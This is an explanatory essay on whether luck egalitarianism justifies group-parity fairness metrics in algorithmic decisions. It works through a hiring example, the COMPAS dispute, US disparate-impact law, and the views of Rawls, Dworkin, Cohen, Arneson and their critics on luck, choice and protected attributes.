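# Luck egalitarianism as a justification for equal outcomes across groups in algorithmic fairness

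## Group parity, luck egalitarianism and the argument that joins them

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions, and the decisions people make with them, are fair to the people they concern. Banks use such predictions to choose borrowers, employers use them to screen applicants, and some American courts consult them before setting bail. Much of the field compares groups. A researcher sorts people by a protected attribute (a trait such as ethnicity, religion, nationality or gender, on the basis of which the law or a fairness test restricts unequal treatment) and checks whether some statistic of the decisions is the same in every group. Any requirement that the statistic be the same is a form of group-parity fairness. Researchers proposed the first of these requirements in the mid-2000s, as Binns (2020) recounts in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group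 Fairness*. Researchers have since proposed more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mentions a survey by the philosopher Brian Hedden that covers eleven statistical measures.

A requirement that groups have equal statistics needs a moral justification, since nobody objects to many of the differences between groups. One candidate is luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. People do not choose their ethnicity or country of birth, so a luck egalitarian would object if they got fewer jobs or loans because of either. That objection can seem to lead almost directly to the demand that jobs and loans go to every group at the same rate.

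### The metrics and a hiring example

A stands for a person's group, Y for the fact that the system tries to predict, and D for the decision. In hiring, Y = 1 if the applicant is qualified and Y = 0 if not, and D = 1 if the employer hires the applicant. P(D = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the employer hires. The part after the bar specifies which people to count.

- The base rate of group a is P(Y = 1 | A = a). It is the share of the group that has the outcome in question, here the share that is qualified.
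- Statistical parity, or demographic parity, holds when P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b) for any two groups a and b. Every group gets the favourable decision at the same rate.
- Equalised odds holds when P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), both for y = 1 and for y = 0. Qualified people have the same chance of a job whatever their group, and so do unqualified people.
- Predictive parity holds when P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = b), both for d = 1 and for d = 0. Among people who got the same decision, the same share turns out to be qualified in every group.

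Equalised odds requires two rates to be equal across groups. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the employer hires, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it hires.

Suppose 100 Blue people and 100 Red people apply for jobs, and 60 of the Blues and 40 of the Reds are qualified. The base rates are 60% and 40%. An employer with a perfect predictor hires every qualified applicant and nobody else, so 60 Blues and 40 Reds get jobs. An employer who wants statistical parity might hire 50 from each group. If that employer still hires as many qualified people as possible, all 50 Blues are qualified, and 10 of the 50 Reds are not.

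| | Perfect predictor: Blue | Perfect predictor: Red | 50 and 50: Blue | 50 and 50: Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share hired | 60/100 = 60% | 40/100 = 40% | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 60/60 = 100% | 40/40 = 100% | 50/60 = 83% | 40/40 = 100% |
| False positive rate | 0/40 = 0% | 0/60 = 0% | 0/40 = 0% | 10/60 = 17% |
| Qualified among those hired | 60/60 = 100% | 40/40 = 100% | 50/50 = 100% | 40/50 = 80% |
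| Qualified among those rejected | 0/40 = 0% | 0/60 = 0% | 10/50 = 20% | 0/50 = 0% |

The perfect predictor meets equalised odds and predictive parity but fails statistical parity, because an employer who makes no mistakes hires each group at its base rate, and the base rates differ. Hiring 50 from each group satisfies statistical parity but violates the other two metrics. The employer then makes 20 mistakes, rejecting ten qualified Blues and hiring ten unqualified Reds. Choosing a different equal number does not reduce the total. At 60 each, the employer hires 20 unqualified Reds, at 40 each it rejects 20 qualified Blues, and anywhere in between the two kinds of mistake still add up to 20.

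Statistical parity also permits worse outcomes than this, because it considers only how many people are selected from each group. An employer could pick 50 qualified Blues and then draw 50 Reds by lot. On average, 20 of those Reds would be qualified and 30 would not, while another 20 qualified Reds would be left out, yet the selection would still satisfy the metric. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues raised this worry in 2012, as Binns reports, and proposed a rival idea called individual fairness, which holds that people who are similar in the respects that matter for the task should get similar decisions.

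When base rates differ between groups, a decision system cannot in general satisfy statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. A perfectly accurate system violates statistical parity, as in the example. A system that is less than perfectly accurate cannot satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to 2016 papers by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and by Alexandra Chouldechova.

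Those papers grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that many American states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, a difference in false positive rates. Defenders of COMPAS replied that it satisfied predictive parity, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims were accurate. COMPAS did not use race as an input, so the gap in errors did not come from an instruction to treat black defendants differently.

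### A parity test in American employment law

Employers in the United States have been subject to a loose form of statistical parity since long before machine learning. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an Office of Legal Counsel opinion by Justice Department lawyers hostile to the doctrine, recounts the history. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Court held that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbade them even without proof that the company meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

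In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted joint guidelines on how employers select staff. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). The rule is therefore a looser form of statistical parity. The perfect predictor in the Blue and Red example fails it, because 40% divided by 60% is 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.8. An employer who hired all 60 qualified Blues would have to hire 48 Reds to pass, eight of them unqualified.

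It is also weaker than statistical parity because a gap does not settle the case, which matters for any attempt to read a moral principle into it. Under the guidelines, an employer can keep a selection procedure with an adverse impact by validating it, which means gathering evidence that it measures something the job requires. In court, a plaintiff first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less impact, if the employer refuses to adopt it. An employer with a perfect predictor would have a strong defense at the second stage and would probably keep hiring 60 and 40.

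The EEOC extended this framework to software in a May 2023 technical assistance document, which had no legal force of its own, on how to assess adverse impact in selection tools that use artificial intelligence (EEOC, 2023). In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts, and in December the Justice Department rescinded parts of its own rules on discrimination in federally funded programmes.

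The more serious setback came on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main objection is that an employer who faces liability for a statistical gap will be tempted to hire by race to close it. The office cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which had to choose between risking a lawsuit and discarding a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. Under the office's preferred reading, a disparity matters only as evidence of intentional discrimination, tests and background checks are treated as job related from the outset, and an employer can be liable only for a practice with no plausible connection to the job.

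Several agencies have acted on the opinion. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has moved to rescind the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. In its agenda, the commission projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, so the EEOC would keep the four-fifths rule until then.

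Its removal there would not end disparate-impact law. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII and that employees can still bring private claims and claims under state law. The EEOC says other agencies could keep applying the guidelines if it rescinded them, and the Labor Department has its own copy of the text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to automated hiring, has defended disparate-impact doctrine as one of the few tools available against AI screening systems that reject qualified people for reasons nobody can explain. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the question to ask of any screening device is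 "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

Much of this disagreement is about why a gap between groups matters. If it matters only as a sign that somebody intended to discriminate, then an employer with a 60 to 40 split and no such intention has done nothing wrong, and there is no independent reason to require parity. Burrows's question makes the gap a reason to check the screening tool as well, but a tool that passes the check may still produce the gap. If nobody meant any harm and the predictor makes no mistakes, an objection to the gap between Blues and Reds requires a principle on which the unequal result is itself unjust.

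### From luck to parity

Luck egalitarians sort the causes of inequality into luck and choice. Brute luck is good or bad fortune that does not come from a gamble the person chose to take, such as being born with a disability or to poor parents. Option luck is the result of a deliberate gamble that the person could have foreseen and declined, such as a loss at the casino. Luck egalitarians consider inequalities unjust when they come from brute luck, but not when they come from free choices with foreseeable consequences or from informed risks that turned out badly, however large the inequalities are. They disagree about where to draw the line between luck and choice, and in particular about whether natural talent is a matter of luck for which the talented should get no extra reward. Their shared standard does not depend on anyone's intentions, so a person can suffer this kind of injustice even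 if no employer, bank or court has wronged them.

The argument from this view to group-parity fairness has five steps:

1. It is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of something they did not choose.
2. People do not choose their protected attributes.
3. Gaps between groups, such as the gap in hiring between Blues and Reds, come from those attributes.
4. What is unjust between individuals is also unjust between groups, so these gaps are unjust.
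5. Decision systems should therefore make some statistic equal across groups.

In the example, nobody chose to be Red, Reds get two jobs for every three that go to Blues, and so the employer should change how it hires. In this brief form the argument is attractive, partly because it does not depend on anyone having acted badly, which makes it well suited to automated decisions. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) first discusses theories that say discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's animosity or contempt, and observes that software has neither. Binns also considers the idea that discrimination is wrong because it judges people by generalisations about their group. Predictive models work by generalising, so this idea would condemn all of them, including those that treat all groups alike. Binns suggests that egalitarian norms may provide a better basis, and that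 "fairness" in machine learning is a placeholder for a variety of egalitarian concerns.

The claim that group gaps come from protected attributes can mean two things. The first is that the employer marks Reds down for being Red. The perfect predictor does not do this, since it would identify the same qualified people without any information about colour. The second is that being Red has made people less likely to become qualified, for example because they went to worse schools or because employers refused to train their parents. The argument applies to the perfect predictor only in the second sense, and then it depends on a history that the hiring figures do not contain. The same 60 and 40 could have arisen in a society where Blues and Reds had equal chances and tended to want different careers.

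The conclusion also leaves open which statistic to equalise. Someone who thinks the gap in qualifications is itself the product of bad luck will not be content with equalised odds, because the perfect predictor satisfies it and still reproduces the gap in who gets jobs. That person has reason to ask for statistical parity. Someone who objects only to bad luck that occurs after people have become qualified, in the form of a test that misjudges Reds more often than Blues, could accept both equalised odds and the 60 to 40 split.

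The best-known statement of the link between the two ideas, in Binns's 2020 paper, is guarded. Binns writes that egalitarians would typically class gender and race among the attributes that cannot justify unequal shares. In so far as egalitarians want to equalise outcomes between such groups, their view "might seem to be the natural corresponding normative principle" behind group fairness. Binns does not set out the five steps or endorse the conclusion as it stands. Binns also argues that luck egalitarianism fits individual fairness just as well, because someone must decide which applicants count as similar, and that decision can already allow for bad luck. For example, if two applicants have the same exam score but one sat the exam in a second language, a luck egalitarian can rate that applicant higher without using any group statistic.

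Binns's other illustration is about college admissions. Suppose an admissions panel agrees that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points on the SAT, the American entrance test. The panel could impose statistical parity, or it could treat an applicant from that group with 1500 points as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600 and make the same decision for similar applicants. If the panel concluded instead that the difference in scores came from personal choices, luck egalitarianism would give it no reason to do either. The panel's belief about the cause of the gap therefore matters more than the choice between a group metric and an individual one.

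The two illustrations are not quite equivalent, though. The applicant who sat the exam in a second language gets credit for a disadvantage they personally had, while the 100 points are a group average given to every member, including any who grew up in comfort.

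## What luck egalitarianism condemns and what it permits

Whether a luck egalitarian should object when Blues get 60 jobs and Reds get 40 depends on how much of the difference is due to luck. Luck egalitarians give different answers because they disagree about what people should have equal amounts of, and about which differences come from luck and which from choice. Much of the disagreement goes back to John Rawls. The others use his account of luck, though his own theory gives choice a smaller role.

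### Rawls and the two lotteries

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls compared a person's start in life to the result of two lotteries. The social lottery determines the family and class a child grows up in, and the natural lottery determines the child's biological potential. Nobody deserves the result of a lottery, so nobody can justify a larger share of income by claiming to have deserved the start that led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* explains that Rawls used this argument against what he called the system of natural liberty, in which everyone has the same legal right to seek any position and selectors judge applicants on merit alone. He thought this system unjust because it lets the two lotteries shape people's shares. The hiring example with the perfect predictor closely matches this system, since anyone can apply and the employer considers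 only qualifications.

Rawls's remedy was the difference principle, which says that an inequality is unjust if the worst-off people are less well off than they could be. Talented people may earn more only if this also benefits those who did badly in the lotteries. Rawls distributes primary goods, meaning basic social resources such as income and wealth.

Rawls's theory treats choice unevenly. Rawls held people responsible for their tastes, so someone who is miserable without fine wine has no claim to extra income. But he gave no separate reward for effort, because gifted people are more likely to try hard and nobody can adjust for that. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, reads this as a practical objection that some effort deserves credit but we cannot tell how much. Cohen replies that the difficulty of measuring effort is a poor reason to reward it at zero instead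 of at some rate between zero and full. He also finds it odd that people who are only partly responsible for both their effort and their tastes should get no reward for their effort but bear the full expense of their tastes.

Critics made the related complaint that the difference principle ignores how the worst off came to be badly off, and so requires transfers to people who could work but prefer not to. Luck egalitarianism accommodates that complaint (Brouwer and Kloeg, 2025, *Luck egalitarianism*).

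### Dworkin's gambles and insurance

In two articles from 1981, Ronald Dworkin proposed equalising resources, among which he counted talents and disabilities. On his account, someone born blind therefore has a claim to help. He treated ambitions and preferences as matters of choice, so someone with an expensive hobby pays for it. Dworkin later rejected the label "luck egalitarian", but he introduced the distinction between brute luck and option luck.

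Insurance connects brute luck and option luck. If a person declines affordable cover against going blind and then goes blind, the blindness is bad brute luck, but being worse off because of it is bad option luck. Nobody can insure against being born blind, so Dworkin imagined a market in which they could and asked how much cover the average person would have bought if no one knew who had the condition. The state then collects the premiums as tax and pays the benefits to people who have it. If one person in a hundred has the condition and the average person would have bought cover of $20,000 a year, everyone pays $200 a year, ignoring administrative costs. Dworkin used the same device to decide how much to compensate people for low earning power. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), a set of course notes from Pomona College, points out that the person born blind never chose a level of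 cover, so the scheme only imitates option luck.

Many real choices mix brute luck and option luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a farmer who must choose between a 75% risk of losing the harvest to cold and a 70% risk of losing it to floods. A farmer who takes the first option and loses the harvest did gamble, but could have lowered the risk by only five percentage points, so the loss is mostly brute luck. Likewise, if every occupation within a person's reach pays badly, the fact that they chose one of them is weak evidence that their low pay is option luck.

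### Access to advantage and opportunity for welfare

Cohen thought Dworkin had drawn the line in the wrong place, because people can be unlucky in their preferences and sensations as well as in their resources. He imagined a man whose legs are paralysed and whose arms move unusually well but hurt badly afterwards. An egalitarian would give him a wheelchair without checking whether he is unhappy, so welfare cannot be all that matters. An egalitarian would also pay for medicine to stop the pain, although the man can move his arms better than most people can, so resources cannot be all that matters either.

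Cohen therefore proposed "equal access to advantage", where advantage includes welfare and resources. The aim is to eliminate involuntary disadvantage, which he defined as disadvantage that does not reflect choices the person has made, is making or would make. He preferred "access" to "opportunity" because we ordinarily say that a weak and slow person has the same opportunities as a strong and clever one, and he wanted to count a lack of ability as a lack of access. When an employer lets anyone apply, everyone has an opportunity in the ordinary sense, but a person who could never have become qualified has no access to the job. Cohen also treated choice as a matter of degree, so that the more relevant information people had when they chose, the less they can complain about the result.

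In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) kept welfare as the measure. He defined it as the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after calm and informed reflection. He pictured each person at the start of adulthood facing a decision tree whose branches are possible lives. If V(i, k) is the welfare that person i can expect from the k-th best plan on their tree, then Smith and Jones have equivalent options when V(Smith, k) = V(Jones, k) for every k.

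Equivalent decision trees are not enough if Smith is much worse than Jones at understanding the options or sticking to a plan. Arneson therefore required that Smith and Jones also be equally able to use their options, or that Smith have better options to make up for the difference, or that Smith be responsible for the difference. In a 1995 postscript, he gave examples of how a society might compensate for such differences: guardrails at cliff edges, which help inattentive visitors, and compulsory pension saving, which helps the short-sighted.

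Starting the comparison at adulthood makes a large difference to hiring. According to Stanford University teaching material on Arneson's theory, children who would rather play than work at school do not seem responsible for that choice, at least up to a certain age. Yet a thirteen-year-old who gives up on mathematics may be unable to become an engineer at twenty-five. An employer who sees only the missing qualification cannot tell whether it came from a child's decision or an adult's.

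In the postscript, Arneson also rejected as obviously false his 1989 claim that once people have equal opportunities, any inequality that follows is within their control. Two people can have the same prospects and make equally prudent choices, and then lightning strikes one of them. He made the same point with an example from Brian Barry, in which nurses in a society with a rich class and a poor class secretly shuffle newborn babies, so that everyone has the same prospects at birth until the shuffle ends. Arneson thought this society slightly more just than one without the nurses, but still far from just.

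| | What is to be equal | Where choice begins | Gains from native talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Primary goods, unless inequality helps the worst off | People answer for their tastes, but effort earns no separate reward | Acceptable if they also help the worst off |
| Dworkin | Resources, including talents | With ambitions and preferences | Unfair, so tax them as the imaginary insurance would |
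| Cohen | Access to advantage | With genuine choice, which comes in degrees | Unfair, because capacity is luck |
| Arneson | Opportunity for welfare | At adulthood, with allowance for differences in the ability to choose | Talent should be neither a blessing nor a curse |

### Whether an employer may reward talent

Luck egalitarians disagree with Rawls's difference principle about two kinds of inequality. Suppose high pay for gifted surgeons gives the poorest patients better care than they would get under any other arrangement. Under the difference principle, the surgeons' incomes are not unjust. A luck egalitarian still sees some injustice, because the surgeons are richer through a gift they did not earn, though the benefit to patients may be a good enough reason to accept it. Now suppose someone is poor because they turned down good work. Under the difference principle, their poverty counts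 like anyone else's, while a luck egalitarian sees no injustice in it. According to *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism* (Tan, 2008), both sides distinguish luck from choice but use the distinction for different purposes.

Luck egalitarianism permits employers to consider talent. Rawls applied the difference principle to the main institutions of society, not to each decision within them. Dworkin thought a market was necessary to make people bear the costs of their choices, but he wanted to correct its results afterwards for differences in talent. For example, a hospital could hire the best surgeon, and the state could then tax the surgeon's salary.

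The tax does not remove the whole advantage, though, because a job provides more than a salary. Dworkin himself counted satisfying work as a resource, and he thought that people have a claim beyond their lost income when nobody will pay for the work they prefer. If he is right, a luck egalitarian has some reason to care who gets the job as well as what it pays. But Cohen meant his principle to be followed only as far as other values allow, and patient safety is an obvious limit.

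Correcting for talent also has a limit. One scheme would give each of N people a 1/N share in everyone's working time. Talented people would have to buy back their own time at a high price, because it is in greater demand, and would end up with less freedom than untalented people. Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented. Arneson used it to argue for measuring welfare instead of resources, since someone who strongly wants to control their own time did not choose for it to be so expensive.

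A four-person example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy clarifies the difficulty for hiring. It assumes that talent is entirely a matter of luck and effort entirely a matter of choice, and that total pay stays at 80.

| | Actual reward | A reward that removes luck | Effort | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20 | 22.5 | High | Low |
| Beatrice | 30 | 22.5 | High | High |
| Dorothy | 20 | 17.5 | Low | High |
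| Adam | 10 | 17.5 | Low | Low |

If actual rewards match what each person produces, a model that predicts output will give Claude and Dorothy the same score, although under luck egalitarianism Claude should do better. Making the model more accurate would not help, because their output really is the same.

The case becomes harder if effort depends on talent. Suppose Adam would have worked hard if he had been gifted, and Beatrice would have slacked if she had not been. Adam can then say that he and Beatrice differ only in luck. We could reward people for the effort they would make on average across both situations, which would rank Claude first, Adam and Beatrice equal in the middle, and Dorothy last. But then Beatrice, who in fact works as hard as Claude, would get less than Claude because she would have slacked if she had not been gifted. No employer knows how hard applicants would have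 worked with different talents.

### Responsibility and desert

People often defend hiring by merit by saying that the best applicant deserves the job. Most luck egalitarians rely instead on the idea that people should bear the results of what they are responsible for. Desert and responsibility can differ, as two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades is responsible for his own death but does not deserve to die. A poor saint who stumbles on a gold nugget may deserve the money without being responsible for finding it.

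Arneson's theory depends on the distinction between being responsible for a disadvantage and deserving it. One of his examples is a person who could have been as well off as anyone else but devotes their life to saving whales. That person has done nothing wrong and does not deserve to be worse off, but they have no claim to compensation because they chose the life knowing what they would give up. In the same way, a luck egalitarian who says some unsuccessful applicants are responsible for their lack of qualifications is not calling them lazy or undeserving, since they may have had good reasons to do something else.

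### Unearned disadvantage, advantage and equality

Someone can object to people being worse off through bad luck without objecting to people being better off through good luck, or to people being equal through luck. Franzen (2024), in *What (if anything) is egalitarian about luck egalitarianism?*, separates these objections and sorts luck egalitarians by which they accept. He uses "arbitrary" to mean not reflecting choice, responsibility or desert.

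- Arbitrary disadvantage: a person has less than someone else for arbitrary reasons.
- Arbitrary advantage: a person has more than someone else for arbitrary reasons.
- Arbitrary equality: two people have the same amount, but only for arbitrary reasons.

Arbitrary equality is the least familiar of these. Suppose A works hard to build a house while B relaxes, and then a government error destroys the house. A and B now live equally well, but only because of the error, and most people would think A has a complaint.

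Simple luck egalitarians, in Franzen's terms, object only to arbitrary disadvantage, and he thinks hardly anyone holds this view. Asymmetrical luck egalitarians, of whom Shlomi Segall is the main example, object to arbitrary disadvantage and arbitrary advantage but not to arbitrary equality. Symmetrical luck egalitarians, including Carl Knight and Larry Temkin, object to arbitrary equality as well. Franzen argues that the symmetrical view is not really egalitarian, because its supporters favour equality only when people chose equally well or deserve the same, never for its own sake. He suggests calling the view "responsibilitarianism".

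The argument for parity needs only the objection to arbitrary disadvantage, since its first step concerns people who are worse off. The other two objections matter when nobody knows what caused a gap. Suppose an official can close an income gap between two people but cannot find out whether luck or choice caused it. On the asymmetrical view, closing the gap is the safer course as far as equality is concerned. If luck caused the gap, the official has removed an injustice, and if choice caused it, the new equality is no worse than the old inequality. On the symmetrical view, closing a gap that came from choice creates an injustice, so the official needs evidence about the cause.

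If the same reasoning applied to groups, the asymmetrical view would be much more favorable to statistical parity, because the causes of group gaps are usually in dispute. Even this view only permits parity, and does not require it, when a gap comes from choice. Demanding equal outcomes whatever the cause requires outcome egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad however it arose. Luck egalitarianism began as an attempt to improve on that view.

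### Harshness to the imprudent and to carers

Elizabeth Anderson, who coined the term "luck egalitarianism" in a 1999 critique, objected that the view is cruel to people who choose badly. In her best-known example, a driver causes a crash by making an illegal turn. Paramedics arrive, learn that he is at fault and uninsured, and leave him to die. Anderson argued that at least one luck egalitarian, Eric Rakowski, would have to call this just.

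She made a similar objection about people who look after children or frail relatives without pay. They chose work that the market does not reward, so their low income looks like the result of their own choice, even though others depend on them. The same problem arises for rescuers, such as Brouwer and Kloeg's example of Agnes, who is hurt saving a neighbour from a burning house. She knew the risk and could have stayed outside, so many versions of luck egalitarianism would class her injuries as option luck and give her no claim to help with the medical bills.

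Some luck egalitarians accept the harsh result as just, which leaves room for helping the driver out of charity. Others reply that the luck egalitarian principle does not determine how much a person may lose through a choice, which requires what Brouwer and Kloeg call a principle of stakes. Rakowski's version lets the losses fall wherever they fall. A principle based on desert would have people bear only the losses they deserve, so Agnes would probably get her money back. A principle based on social benefit would probably lead to the same result, since society gains when people save lives. Knight, in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, answers both of Anderson's charges by arguing that she overlooks moderate versions of the view and exaggerates its commitment to unregulated markets. An essay in Boston Review goes further and argues that egalitarians can guarantee everyone essential medical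 treatment, decent housing and an income, regardless of their choices.

These replies answer the charge of cruelty convincingly, but they make the principle less definite. A hiring model might rank an applicant low because she spent five years caring for her father. She has no complaint under Rakowski's principle, because the gap in her work history was her choice, but she probably has one under the desert principle. Her leaving work counts as a choice under both principles, so a luck egalitarian cannot settle the case by sorting its causes into luck and choice.

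### If nothing is chosen

Hard determinists think that every event has causes that guarantee it and that nobody can be responsible for such an event, so nobody is responsible for anything. If they are right, every inequality is a matter of luck. Most philosophers who have considered the question conclude that luck egalitarianism would then require equality of outcome, and Arneson concedes this about his own theory.

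A similar result follows without determinism if we assume that whenever the causes of something are a matter of luck for a person, the thing itself is too. To be responsible for reckless driving, I would have to be responsible for whatever made me reckless, and for the causes of that, and so on back to a time before I was born. Some philosophers treat this conclusion as proof that the assumption is wrong. But the assumption is hard to drop, since we seem to rely on it when we excuse an adult offender because of a deprived childhood.

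The usual response to the problem of free will is compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have prior causes. On one version, people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons, such as ordinary deliberation. This preserves the distinction between luck and choice, but it does not guarantee that much inequality is just, since people who deliberate equally well may face very different options. Cohen instead granted that egalitarians may be stuck with the problem and called that "just tough luck". He added that they do not need a sharp line between luck and choice, because they can redress a disadvantage to the extent that it does not reflect genuine choice.

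The argument for parity needs some things to be chosen, because it singles out protected attributes as unchosen. If hard determinism is true, nobody chooses anything, so every gap between groups is unjust and there is no special reason to compare groups by ethnicity or gender. People don't choose to be idle any more than they choose to be Red, so a gap between diligent and idle workers is as unjust as a gap between Blues and Reds.

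### Hurley's islands

Susan Hurley, in *Justice, Luck and Knowledge* (2003), argued that removing luck and creating equality are different aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with two people stranded on separate islands, one lush and the other barren by luck. A powerful egalitarian drops a shipload of fertiliser on the barren island, making the castaways equally well off. Neither of them controlled the delivery, so their equality is as much a matter of luck for them as their inequality was. It follows that the aim of removing luck can neither justify equality nor determine what equality requires.

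Luck egalitarians mostly accept the point but deny that it undermines their view. They use "neutralising luck" to mean removing the differences that luck makes between people, not removing luck from their lives. Arneson takes equality as the starting point and uses choice to explain why some departures from it are acceptable. Cohen compared Hurley's demand to asking utilitarians to justify their view by the fact that it promotes utility. Opposition to luck is part of luck egalitarianism, so it cannot also be an independent argument for it.

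This reply works, but it makes the argument for parity depend on premises it had not seemed to need. In the hiring example, showing that the 60 to 40 split came from luck does not show that the split should be 50 to 50. The applicants had no more control over the employer's decision to hire 50 from each group than over which schools they went to. Someone who wants equal numbers therefore has to assume that equality is the right starting point and say between whom it should hold.

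All the luck egalitarians discussed here think equality should hold between persons, and their principle gives a reason against some inequalities between them. Under either hiring policy, 100 of the 200 applicants get jobs and 100 do not. Suppose that every unqualified applicant, Blue or Red, lacks qualifications because of a bad school. The 40 unqualified Blues then have the same complaint as the 60 unqualified Reds. Moving ten jobs from qualified Blues to unqualified Reds changes who lacks a job but not how many people do, and nothing in the principle so far explains why the colour of the 100 people without jobs should matter.

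## Whether ethnicity, nationality, gender and religion are unchosen

A premise of the argument for parity is that people do not choose their protected attributes. Whether this is true depends on the attribute and on what a person is supposed to have chosen. Someone can choose to acquire an attribute, to keep it, or to accept losing jobs, loans or respect because of how people and institutions respond to it.

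A person may have chosen to acquire a trait, or be able to change it, without having chosen how others respond to it. Suppose a Blue woman marries a Red man and takes his surname, and employers who see the surname give her fewer interviews. She chose to take the name and could change it back, but she did not choose how employers respond to it. Her husband did not choose the name, which he has had since birth. He could also change it, and he is disadvantaged in the same way.

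A luck egalitarian has reason to ask whether people chose to acquire an attribute, whether they choose to keep it, and whether they control its consequences. Cohen's definition of involuntary disadvantage takes into account choices a person has made, is making or would make, so someone who could easily give up an attribute they were born with may have a weaker complaint than someone who could not. But people are worse off because of an attribute's consequences, which can be beyond their control even when the attribute is not.

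### Ethnicity

People don't choose their ancestry, but hiring and lending systems rarely record it. They record an answer on a form, which depends on the options offered, how the person thinks of themselves and, if an official fills in the form, what the person looks like.

The racial categories in the United States census have changed over time. The census counted "Mexican" as a race in 1930 and dropped the category in 1940, when it went back to counting most Mexican Americans as white. Census takers generally decided which race to record until 1960, when households began to fill in the forms themselves. Since 2000 people have been able to mark more than one race. A person can therefore belong to different groups in successive censuses, either because the census changed or because they now think differently about their ancestry.

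Reclassifying people can also change the gap between groups without changing anyone's luck. In the hiring example, the employer using the perfect predictor hires 60 of 100 Blues and 40 of 100 Reds. Suppose ten applicants with one Blue and one Red parent, eight of whom are hired, tick "Blue" instead of "Red". The employer now hires 68 of 110 Blues, or 62%, and 32 of 90 Reds, or 36%. The gap has grown from 20 to 26 percentage points, although the same people are hired.

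Giving up an ethnic identity is harder than changing the answer on a form. McGann (2012), in *Equal treatment and exemptions*, contrasts it with leaving a chess club. Few people outside the club know or care who its members are, so resigning ends the membership. But other people will go on treating someone as Native American even if that person no longer wishes to identify as one. Some people can avoid this by passing as members of another group, but this depends largely on their looks, which they did not choose either, and passing may require them to hide their relatives.

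Almost nobody chooses the social disadvantages of their ethnicity, but the label in the data may not identify the people who suffer them. If employers reject an applicant because they think she is Red, she has suffered bad luck even if she ticks "Blue". An applicant whose Red parents could not get mortgages has inherited a disadvantage even if employers think he is Blue. Self-description is only a rough guide to both kinds of bad luck, so a researcher would want to know how others see the applicant and what happened to the applicant's family.

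### Nationality

Most people acquire their nationality at birth, as they do their ethnicity. States award citizenship at birth to people born on their territory (*jus soli*) or to the children of citizens (*jus sanguinis*). The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar estimates in *Against birthright privilege* (2012) that about 97% of people worldwide hold their political membership by birthright rather than naturalisation.

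Carens's *Aliens and Citizens* (1987) called citizenship of a rich democracy "the modern equivalent of feudal privilege", since it is an inherited status that greatly improves a person's prospects. Carens asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know where they had been born, just as Rawls had them choose without knowing their class or race. Since anyone might turn out to be a citizen of a poor country who wanted to leave it, Carens thought they would insist on a right to migrate, subject to limits if unrestricted movement threatened public order. Rorotoko's *The Birthright Lottery* (2009), a summary of Shachar's book of that name, likewise treats citizenship as a kind of inherited property.

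Branko Milanovic (2015), in *Global Inequality of Opportunity*, estimated how much is at stake. He took household surveys from 118 countries, covering 94% of the world's population, and adjusted incomes for local prices. He then divided each country's people into 100 equal groups from poorest to richest and calculated the average income of each group. If y(i, j) is the income of group i in country j, his simplest model is

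ln y(i, j) = c(j) + e(i, j)

where c(j) is a single number for each country and e(i, j) is whatever the country does not account for. If there were no inequality inside any country, c(j) would account for all of the variation in log incomes. If every country had the same distribution of income, it would account for none. With data for 2008, Milanovic found that country alone accounts for 73% of the variation when all countries count equally, and for 66% when larger countries count for more.

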